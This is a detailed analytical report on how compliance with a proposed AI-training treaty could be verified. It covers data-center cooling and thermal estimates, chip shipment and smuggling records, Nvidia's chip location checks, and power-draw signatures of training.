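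1. 144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling tower tons.
2. One ton is 15,000 BTU per hour, which equals 4,396 watts.
3. 48,160 tons × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts.

The model's result is within 0.6 percent of this figure. But the permit states a flow of water, and the heat removed also depends on how much the water cools in the tower. The conventional unit assumes a drop of 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6 degrees Celsius). Three gallons of water weigh about 25 pounds, and cooling 25 pounds by 10 degrees every minute releases 15,000 BTU in an hour. If the water in Omaha cools by only 5 degrees, the towers remove half as much heat at the same flow. An evaporative tower also can't cool water as far on a humid day. So the close match confirms that Epoch AI identified and sized the towers correctly, but it doesn't show how much heat they release.

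The towers' nominal capacity of 210.5 megawatts is well over twice the 79 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI assigns to each Omaha building. Ordinary engineering could explain the gap, for instance if Google installed spare towers, planned for very hot weather, or runs the water through with a smaller drop in temperature. An analyst with only the image and the formula would probably have estimated the IT power at 175 megawatts or more, over twice Epoch AI's figure.

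### How far off the estimates are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity can be from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on the temperatures and flows at which the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in its own checks. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it obtained the real cooling capacity. When it compared the model's results with other figures, such as estimates of IT power from the number of chips, the results were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures.

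These checks make the model look somewhat better than it is. Epoch AI says the largest error was originally higher and that it then tuned the model using the reference data, so the range partly measures how well the model fits the data used to tune it. Some of the reference values are also estimates. Epoch AI's finding that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time is a better guide. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, this means an 80 percent chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 megawatts.

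How much such errors matter depends on the rule. Suppose a treaty limited sites to 100 megawatts of IT power. An estimate of 120 would be a reason to look further but only weak evidence of a breach. Even at an estimate of 140, the site would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of being compliant, if the model overestimates as often as it underestimates. At large sites, the errors hardly matter for the draft treaty's limit on a single training run. A site that seemed able to reach that limit in two hours would still need only four if it had half as many chips as estimated.

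The error also depends on how much else the analyst knows. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, Epoch AI's calculations for the first Colossus site in Memphis gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, which is consistent with the published capacity of 300 megawatts. However, a range that wide would also be consistent with many other capacities.

Combining several sources gives a better estimate. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, all between 139 and 190 megawatts. Some came from direct reports of the site's power and others from the cooling and chip models. Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts. It estimates IT power at 103 megawatts per building, which implies a peak PUE of about 1.43, close to the default for operators that are not hyperscalers.

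A later statement by Oracle, which owns the chips, supports the IT figure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that in September 2026 an Oracle executive said six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts, had been delivered to the customer. That is 103 megawatts per building, the same figure that Crusoe, the site's developer, had given earlier. Oracle and Crusoe are business partners, so their agreement doesn't check the figure against an outside measurement. At a secret site, an analyst would have neither statement and would have to rely on the equipment visible from above.

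### Fairwater and the wrong kind of fan

The error figures assume that the analyst has correctly identified the equipment. When Epoch AI mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers, its model estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts that building's IT power at 369 megawatts, about a quarter as much.

The mistake is understandable because Fairwater's fans are even larger than the cooling tower fans in Omaha. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that Fairwater cools its water with 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across. But these fans only blow air past a closed loop of pipes that holds the water, while in a cooling tower some of the water evaporates. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs more than 200 times as much heat as warming a kilogram of air by 10 degrees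 Celsius. Fairwater's 369 megawatts, divided among 172 fans, is about 2 megawatts per fan, compared with the model's estimate of 15 megawatts per fan in Omaha.

Epoch AI became suspicious because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. The regional grid operator was planning for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft load in the same town in 2026, which an analyst could have taken as confirmation of the mistaken estimate. Photographs of the site were better evidence. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, identifies the fan structures as dry coolers in his public notes on the project and links the building to a Microsoft project of 450 megawatts. If 450 megawatts is the facility's total power, it fits the current estimate well, since 369 megawatts times the default peak PUE of 1.2 is 443 megawatts.

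The correction took some time to reach the published numbers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) put each building at around a gigawatt, about twice the current estimate, though it warned that its estimates for Fairwater were more speculative than its others. Someone using this respected source in November 2025 to check a declared capacity of 450 megawatts would have found an apparent violation at a site that was complying.

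### Colossus 2 and the missing gigawatt

A cooling estimate also contradicted Elon Musk's claim in January 2026 that Colossus 2, xAI's second large data center in Memphis, had reached one gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that a satellite image that Epoch AI published showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. Even if the actual cooling capacity were twice the estimate, the largest error that the specifications suggest, the site could have cooled only about 700 megawatts of computers.

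Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives a timeline of the site.

| Date | What images showed | Estimated IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for 200 MW | None yet |
| October 19, 2025 | Gas turbines apparently connected | 239 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | First array of large condensers almost complete, more chillers | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | First array operating, second about half built | 490 MW |
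| June 15, 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW | 946 MW |

The chiller count at the start of the timeline has some independent support. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers in August 2025 and also concluded that they could remove roughly 200 megawatts. A better check came later from SpaceX, which xAI had joined. SpaceX's filing for its planned sale of shares describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia chips with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers alone, and multiplying it by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives the 239 megawatts in the table. For June, the estimates were about 850 megawatts from the cooling, about 900 from the gas turbines, and 946 from the filing.

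In January, the site had considerably more cooling than it was using, because builders install cooling before the chips that need it. A count of cooling units therefore gives only a rough upper limit on the load, so it is stronger evidence against a claim that a site is large than for a claim that it is busy. The accuracy of that limit also depends on how well the analyst can see the equipment, and Epoch AI's model gives no limit for Amazon's standard buildings.

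Counting existing equipment is also easier than predicting when more will arrive. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026. It later estimated that the site had only 490 megawatts of IT power in April, or less than 700 megawatts for the whole facility even at a peak PUE of 1.4.

### Finished buildings and running computers

A complete building with all its cooling in place may still be idle. At Fairwater, the first building looked complete in an image from January 28, 2026, but Microsoft announced that it had begun operating only on April 16, eleven weeks later. An observer could also wrongly assume that an unfinished site is idle, since computers can start running in one part of it while construction continues around them.

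Epoch AI often judges that a building is running from how long ago construction seemed to end. It dated the opening of the first Omaha building to April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five. This is a reasonable way to estimate when a company that wants to start earning money from its expensive chips will use them, but it doesn't involve observing any computing. It would be unreliable for a state that had put up a building but could not get the chips.

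Parked cars provide a little more evidence. In September 2025, Epoch AI saw many neatly parked cars beside the first building in Abilene, but trucks and construction equipment beside the second, and concluded that only the first was fully operational. The following March, the third and fourth buildings looked finished but had fewer cars beside them than the first two, so Epoch AI suspected that they were still starting up. A month later, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operating at the site, which is about what two buildings use. The cars had therefore been a better clue than the buildings' finished appearance. Still, the Federation of American Scientists study is right to call vehicles a weak sign of activity. They show that staff are probably present, but staff also work at warehouses and at data centers whose computers are off.

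Computers may also stop running after a site has opened. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. In an image taken on one of those days, the roofs, chillers and substations would have looked the same as when the site was running.

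Cooling equipment sometimes shows that a site is operating. Cooling towers release moist air, which can form a visible cloud of vapor, and the blades of a large turning fan may blur in a very sharp image. The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that a site is idle. Vapor disperses quickly in warm, dry air, and sites that cool mainly with dry air, like Abilene and Fairwater, produce none. Blur is difficult to see on the small fans of a chiller. A blurred fan also doesn't show how heavily the site is being used. The Federation of American Scientists study notes that satellite images can't show fan speed, and concludes that Epoch AI's calculations approximate capacity, not energy use.

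### Measuring heat from a distance

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which warm surfaces emit more strongly than cool ones, so it can in principle show activity at a site as well as what has been built there. US government laboratories have studied this for decades, partly because sites suspected of secret nuclear work often have cooling towers, and the heat from those towers indicates how much a site is producing.

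*Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* compared infrared images of a nuclear power station in Georgia with computer simulations. As one reactor was shutting down, the images clearly showed changes in the temperature of the tower's plume, which agreed with calculations of the tower's energy balance. Plume volume was a less reliable measure. Estimates from video cameras at three angles were typically 20 to 30 percent larger than the simulated volume, and one was twice as large.

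Sobecki and colleagues at the Savannah River National Laboratory later estimated the heat output of fan-driven cooling towers from pictures of their vapor plumes (*Assessment of mechanical draft cooling tower thermal emissions from visual images*, 2023). The average error was 6 to 12 percent, depending on which weather data they used. This method is much more accurate than counting fans, and it measures the heat the towers are releasing instead of the heat they could release. But it needs a visible plume and good local weather data, and it can't measure a dry-cooled site.

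A tower's temperature is hard to measure directly because a thermal camera barely detects the hot air and mainly records solid surfaces, such as fan blades and supports. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (2009) explains that the radiation leaving a tower depends on its materials and internal shape, and passes through vapor before reaching the sensor. An analyst therefore needs a detailed model of the tower to convert its brightness in a thermal image into megawatts of heat.

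Commercial satellites can now take much sharper thermal images. The British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. At that resolution, a 5.5-meter cooling tower fan spans less than two pixels, but a row of chillers or a section of roof spans many. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says the company's images can show when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it, and which substation units are under load.

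Both claims are physically plausible, but SatVu made them while advertising to investors and gives no error rates or comparison with metered power. Its example image shows a bitcoin mine in Texas. SatVu also promises continuous monitoring "regardless of weather", which is hard to believe because thick clouds block infrared radiation and a satellite sees a site only when it passes overhead. The Federation of American Scientists study says useful signatures should be visible at 3.5-meter resolution but leaves the testing to future research.

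### Warm roofs mistaken for warm computers

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) looked for the heat of data centers from space, using two decades of surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS instruments on a grid of 500-meter cells. For data centers outside dense cities, it compared the temperature in each month around the start of operations with the average of the preceding five years, after removing seasonal changes. From about 6,700 data points, it found that the surface warmed by an average of 2.07 degrees Celsius when a data center began operating, with a range from 0.3 to 9.1 degrees. It measured an average rise of 1 degree up to 4.5 kilometers away.

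This warming may not come from the computers, so free satellite data may not show when a data center started up. Marinoni and colleagues did not compare the data centers with other new buildings, and roofs and parking lots are hotter than the grass they replace. In a blog post, Andy Masley calculates that this could explain the whole effect. A grid cell covers 250,000 square meters. If a building and its pavement take up a tenth of it and are 20 degrees warmer than grass, the cell's average rises by 2 degrees, even with every computer switched off.

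Masley also calculates how much waste heat could contribute to the warming. If a 100-megawatt data center's heat were spread evenly over the ground within 1.6 kilometers, each square meter would receive about 12.5 watts. The study reports 1.5 degrees of warming at that distance, which would take at least 15 watts per square meter to sustain. But most of the heat rises and blows away. Masley estimates that 2 to 5 percent reaches the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 degrees, or 1 to 3 percent of the reported effect. By the same arithmetic, a gigawatt site might warm its surroundings by 0.2 to 0.5 degrees, so waste heat could matter more at the largest sites.

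Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, reaches a similar conclusion for the Uptime Institute and adds that most of the data centers in the study were small, around 10 to 20 megawatts. Masley admits to having no good explanation for why the temperature jumps in the month when operations begin, even though roofs and parking lots appear earlier. The opening dates in the database may be inaccurate. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, because operators normally install servers gradually, so the temperature should keep rising for months.

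The study would be a bad basis for an accusation, since a new warehouse could produce the same signal as a new data center. A more useful test would compare thermal images of a finished building before and after its computers start up, and check them against metered power. Ideally, the images would be taken at night, when the sun isn't heating the roof. No such test of a data center appears to have been published. The best evidence so far that thermal images can show load comes from power stations, whose cooling towers release far more heat than most data centers.

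### Equal loads look alike

If such tests go well and thermal images can one day measure a site's heat to within a few percent, an analyst could say with some confidence that a hall is using 100 megawatts, which would be a great improvement on counting fans. If the owner had declared the hall empty, the measurement would be strong evidence that the declaration was false.

The analyst would still not know what the computers were doing. If one hall uses 100 megawatts to train a model and an identical hall uses 100 megawatts to answer users' questions, both release the same heat through the same equipment. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat in both cases, because the stored model and the optical signals that carry answers out of the building contain almost no energy. The two loads may vary differently from minute to minute, but a satellite that passes overhead only occasionally can't follow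 those changes.

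## What chip shipment records add

Cooling equipment and heat can show roughly how much power a building's computers use, but ordinary computers give off the same heat as AI chips. An analyst can use records of production, sales and shipments to learn whether a country or company has AI chips, and how many. These records track a chip fairly well to its first buyer or the last border it crosses, but they rarely show which building it went to and never show whether anyone has switched it on.

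### Customs records, sales figures and factory output

Most AI chips cross a border on their way to a data center, and customs officers record the shipment. Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, joining the processor and its memory into a finished unit. Epoch AI used this fact to build a database of chip imports, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. China has a higher share of the chips themselves, about 18 percent, so the average chip there has roughly half the computing performance of the average chip elsewhere.

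Company accounts provide another count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how its researchers estimate world sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. Public companies have to report their revenue, so the totals are reliable, but their accounts often identify only the first buyer. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), two direct customers accounted for 36 percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, but these customers may not be the companies that use the chips. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip might pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

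Revenue is also a poor measure of computing performance unless the analyst knows which chips the customer bought. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) mentions that China imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. These chips equaled about 220,000 H100s in computing performance, or $82,000 per H100-equivalent. In an American smuggling case, servers worth $2.5 billion equaled about 141,000 H100s, or $18,000 per H100-equivalent. The same amount of money can therefore buy four or five times as much computing performance in one case as in another.

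For chips that never cross a border, analysts have to estimate factory output. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) bases its estimate on memory supply, because a shortage of fast memory limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can make. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei has enough slower Chinese memory for 750,000 chips, stockpiled and previously smuggled foreign memory for 430,000, fast Chinese memory for 240,000, and other smuggled memory for 80,000. The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia.

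The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. This matches Epoch AI's total but gives it only limited support, because half of that total comes from another press report about Huawei's plans.

Under a treaty, an analyst could compare such totals with what a state declares. If the records added up to 3 million H100-equivalents and the state had declared 2 million, the difference would need an explanation, though it could arise in several ways without cheating.

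### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

Companies often have the bill sent to one country and the chips to another. In the first half of fiscal 2026, customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for 21 percent of Nvidia's revenue. According to Nvidia's quarterly filing, quoted by Wccftech, customers use Singapore to centralize their invoices, and the products are "almost always shipped elsewhere". Most of the bills were for American customers, according to *NVIDIA Q2 2026*, a summary of the company's earnings call.

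Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue also depends on which address Nvidia uses to sort it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026) reports that Nvidia booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, nearly half of its revenue for about the same period. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia switched from sorting revenue by billing address to sorting it by the location of the customer's headquarters, so servers that a Californian company buys for a data center in Malaysia now count as American. Singapore's share could therefore differ between the old and new figures even if every chip traveled the same route as before. According to the *Segment Information* note in Nvidia's annual report, the end customer and the shipping location may still be somewhere other than the headquarters location.

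Resale and rental also make it harder to tell from shipment records who is using the chips. A company may lawfully sell servers it no longer needs, and the new owner may have no duty to tell the manufacturer. Epoch AI notes that selling chips inside China is legal even if they were smuggled in against American law. An owner can also rent chips to another user without moving them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the world's chips and points out that most developers of leading models don't own the ones they use.

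Some chips and parts are in storage. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early fiscal 2026 for excess H20 inventory and purchase commitments after the US government began to require a license for exporting the chip to China. Huawei's stockpiled parts, by contrast, add to its later chip output. Its 430,000 chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory depend partly on memory left over from the end of 2024, so an analyst who looked only at Chinese memory production in 2026 would have expected far fewer chips.

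Chips may also reach the right building before there is electricity to run them. In Memphis, xAI had to wait in 2025 for a decision on its second 150 megawatts, enough for 125,000 H100s at 1.2 kilowatts each. If a company in that position took delivery of that many chips before the utility approved the power, the shipment records would include 125,000 chips that could not yet run.

Even without a shortage of power, installation takes time, and this matters a great deal in a fast-growing industry. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth is steady and every chip takes equally long to install, the share of all computing ever sold that is not yet running is:

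share not yet running = 1 − 2.5^(−delay in years)

A three-month delay gives 20 percent, and a six-month delay gives 37 percent. Late projects are common enough that Nvidia can now take chips back from a cloud company whose data center falls behind schedule, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Deliveries can also stop after a buyer has ordered. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, November 26, 2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

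Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, a gap of 37 percent. American investigators suspect that chips went to China. They may be right, but a company that grew as fast as the market and took six months to install its chips would have the same gap. In its model, Epoch AI allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

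### What Malaysia's trade figures can establish

Customs codes also create mismatches because no international code is reserved for AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231 as a proxy, which covers processors and controllers, and finds world imports of $304 billion in 2023, including ordinary processors of every kind. World Trade Atlas warns that such codes cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, and that a rise in value may reflect higher prices rather than more goods.

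A sudden change in shipments can still be informative. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Ordinary office computers are unlikely to explain that growth. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* left open whether Malaysia was building its own AI data centers or passing the chips on to China, and noted that buyers were stocking up before a new American export rule took effect. All three explanations could have been true at once.

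Comparing two countries' records of the same trade is a better test. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of chips as the $2.5 billion in the smuggling case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

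This gap can fairly be called "consistent with" smuggling, but legal trade could also produce it. An importing country may record where goods were made, while an exporting country may record the first place it sends them. Servers made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could then appear in China's records as imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's records as exports to China.

Some shipment records are false. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted AI servers worth $12.2 million declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the smuggling case, the shipment would contain about 390 chips. Nobody would notice that many chips in national trade statistics, but it is more than 20 times the number the draft treaty would allow outside a declared facility.

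### Estimates of chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have tried to estimate how many got there anyway. Their work is the closest existing parallel to checking a treaty with shipment records. Epoch AI used two methods to make the most detailed estimate, which covers chips that smugglers physically moved into China by the end of 2025.

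Epoch AI estimated chip diversion from indictments and investigative reporting. The alleged cases it could find totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The two largest make up most of this total, and both are uncertain. For example, the US Justice Department accuses Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion in servers, but explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI therefore reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, then divided it by the share of smuggling that it thinks becomes public.

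Hardly anyone knows what that share is. Epoch AI assumes 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60), partly because about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud come to light. A rough calculation shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China:

- If 80 percent of smuggling comes to light, the true total is about 190,000.
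- If 25 percent does, it is 600,000.
- If 10 percent does, it is 1.5 million.

These results cover almost all of Epoch AI's range for this route, which is 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000. Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 percent of chip smuggling is hidden.

The resale-based estimate multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

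Epoch AI combines the two routes into a median of 660,000 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than the range from either route alone because Epoch AI averaged random draws from both, so their errors partly cancel. The narrowing would be fully justified if the routes were independent, but they share some cases and news reports, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

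Two earlier estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), an American think tank, used press reports and other evidence to estimate smuggling in 2024. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, then extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table gives all three estimates as Epoch AI compares them, with the range converted into clusters of 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about four months.

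| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Clusters of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 | 0.1 to 6 |
| Zakaria | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 2 to 13 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 3 to 16 |

The three estimates overlap, but this only weakly supports them because Zakaria built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. A newer figure is near the top of the range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.2 kilowatts each, this would be 1.25 million H100s, although it may include chips that arrived in 2026. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and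 thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

These ranges are far too wide to verify a training ban. The gap between Epoch AI's lower and upper figures is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000, so a whole cluster could be missing from the declared total without showing up in the estimate. The draft treaty's limits are much lower, and a tenth of such a cluster would be more than enough to break them. The estimates do show that chips can leave the legal trade on a large scale, and that investigators may take years to find out.

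### The case for tracking chips instead of buildings

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart nevertheless argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centers, partly because small clusters are hard to find, as discussed above for sites of 5,000 H100s. They add that a cheater could put such a cluster into one of the many existing data centers with enough power. A state might even power the cluster with naval reactors. The United States has at least 100, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.

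Chips are also more closely tied to what a treaty would regulate than power use is. When Scher and Thiergart were writing, more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI. Requiring states to declare every data center above 5 megawatts would cover hundreds or thousands of buildings, including some that run classified government networks. Inspectors entering one would still have to start by checking whether it held AI chips.

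The best argument for using chip shipment records is that fewer than 20 factories make the processors for AI chips, and only a few companies can run them. Watching these factories is a much smaller task than searching a country for data centers that may look like warehouses. It would also make distributed training less of a problem, because a chip leaves the same factory whether it is going to a site with 5,000 chips or one with 100,000.

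Tracking would then work like bookkeeping:

chips that should be present = first count + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips

The first count is a serious weakness, because an error in it carries over into every later balance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the computing available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely, so the number inside the country is smaller. Still, the difference between the low and high ends of the range equals 30 clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. If a state hid some of its chips before the first count, perfect records from then on would not reveal them.

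Growth would slowly reduce this problem. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and trackers covered every new chip, the untracked chips would make up 40 percent of the world's computing power after one year and 16 percent after two. But a ban on training might well end that growth, and the old chips would then remain a large share of the total, and just as useful for a prohibited run, until they wore out.

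Outsiders can estimate domestic chip production only indirectly because they lack access to the factories. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would fill almost nine clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's but could be as much as 6 percent. If Nvidia produces 23 million H100-equivalents, 6 percent would be about 1.4 million, half a million more than the central estimate. Counting the chips as they leave the factory would resolve this uncertainty, but that requires the state's consent or a very good source inside.

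Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their approach needs a trustworthy first count and protection against smuggling. They recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, though they expect monitoring chips to be more reliable. That seems right if the states cooperate. If they don't, an outsider has roughly the kind of evidence used to estimate smuggling, and a large new building may be easier to find than the chips inside it.

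### Nvidia's location checks in late 2026

Some tracking of individual chips has already begun. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks where chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone.

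The software uses server data and signal delay to judge whether a chip is in an authorized place, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). To measure delay, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. A cheater can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer. For this reason, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as hard to falsify, though much less precise than GPS.

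The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could let another computer near the trusted server answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists further limits. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or which chips it covers. The software relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Epoch AI estimates that about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 belonged to the generation before those, so this system could not have tracked most of them. The requirement also does not apply to the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

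According to CSET, delay-based checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. That is accurate enough for most export controls, which mainly depend on which country a chip is in. It would be less useful for the draft treaty, which allows chips only at declared facilities. If someone moved 5,000 chips from a declared data center to a secret one across town, the checks might not detect the move.

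Even a chip's exact location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China. Remote use is common. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing.

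A US Commerce Department rule on remote use took effect on November 19, 2026. Faisal reports that a data center abroad now needs an American license if it supplies companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the points normally used in American export rules, an H100 has about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, enough to reach the draft treaty's upper training threshold in 15 days.

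Nvidia has also begun to ask neoclouds for each customer's name and capacity needs before allocating chips. Such a list would help an investigator who knows a building's owner find the tenant, but it would not show what the tenant was computing.

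## Telling training from serving users by power draw

Changes in a data center's power draw, from second to second and over the day, may show whether its chips are training a model or serving users. Knowing who rents the chips is not enough to tell. In a large training run, thousands of chips work and wait together, while chips that serve users work mostly independently. A fast enough power meter can record this difference. In experiments on single chips and small servers, classifiers identified ordinary workloads correctly at least 97 percent of the time. The evidence for whole data centers comes from simulations. Some large operators also now smooth out the fluctuations in their power draw to protect the grid.

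### Why thousands of chips pause together

Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, explain the fluctuations with power readings from a large training job on H100 servers. They work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Each step of such a job goes as follows:

1. Every chip runs its own share of the data through the model and calculates how the parameters should change. This takes close to the chip's maximum rated power.
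2. The chips exchange their results and average them, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. While they wait for the network, their power can fall almost to the idle level.
3. The chips update the parameters and start the next step. None of them can start until the exchange is complete, so one slow chip delays all the others.

A training step may take less than a second or tens of seconds, depending on the job. In the readings from the H100 servers, most of the fluctuation in power draw was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second).

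An H100's power falls by about 80 percent almost instantly when it starts to communicate, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a rack power supply to absorb these swings. If 50,000 H100s rated at 700 watts did this together, the site's load would fall by 28 megawatts. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3.1, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes. Engineers can make the drop smaller by letting chips compute while they communicate, but in most large jobs the chips still have to wait at the end of a step.

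The swings are visible at the level of a whole site because the chips are synchronized:

swing of N synchronized chips = N × swing of one chip

swing of N independent chips ≈ √N × swing of one chip

If the power draw of each of 10,000 chips varies by 500 watts, the total varies by 5 megawatts when the chips' draws rise and fall together, but only by about 50 kilowatts when they vary independently.

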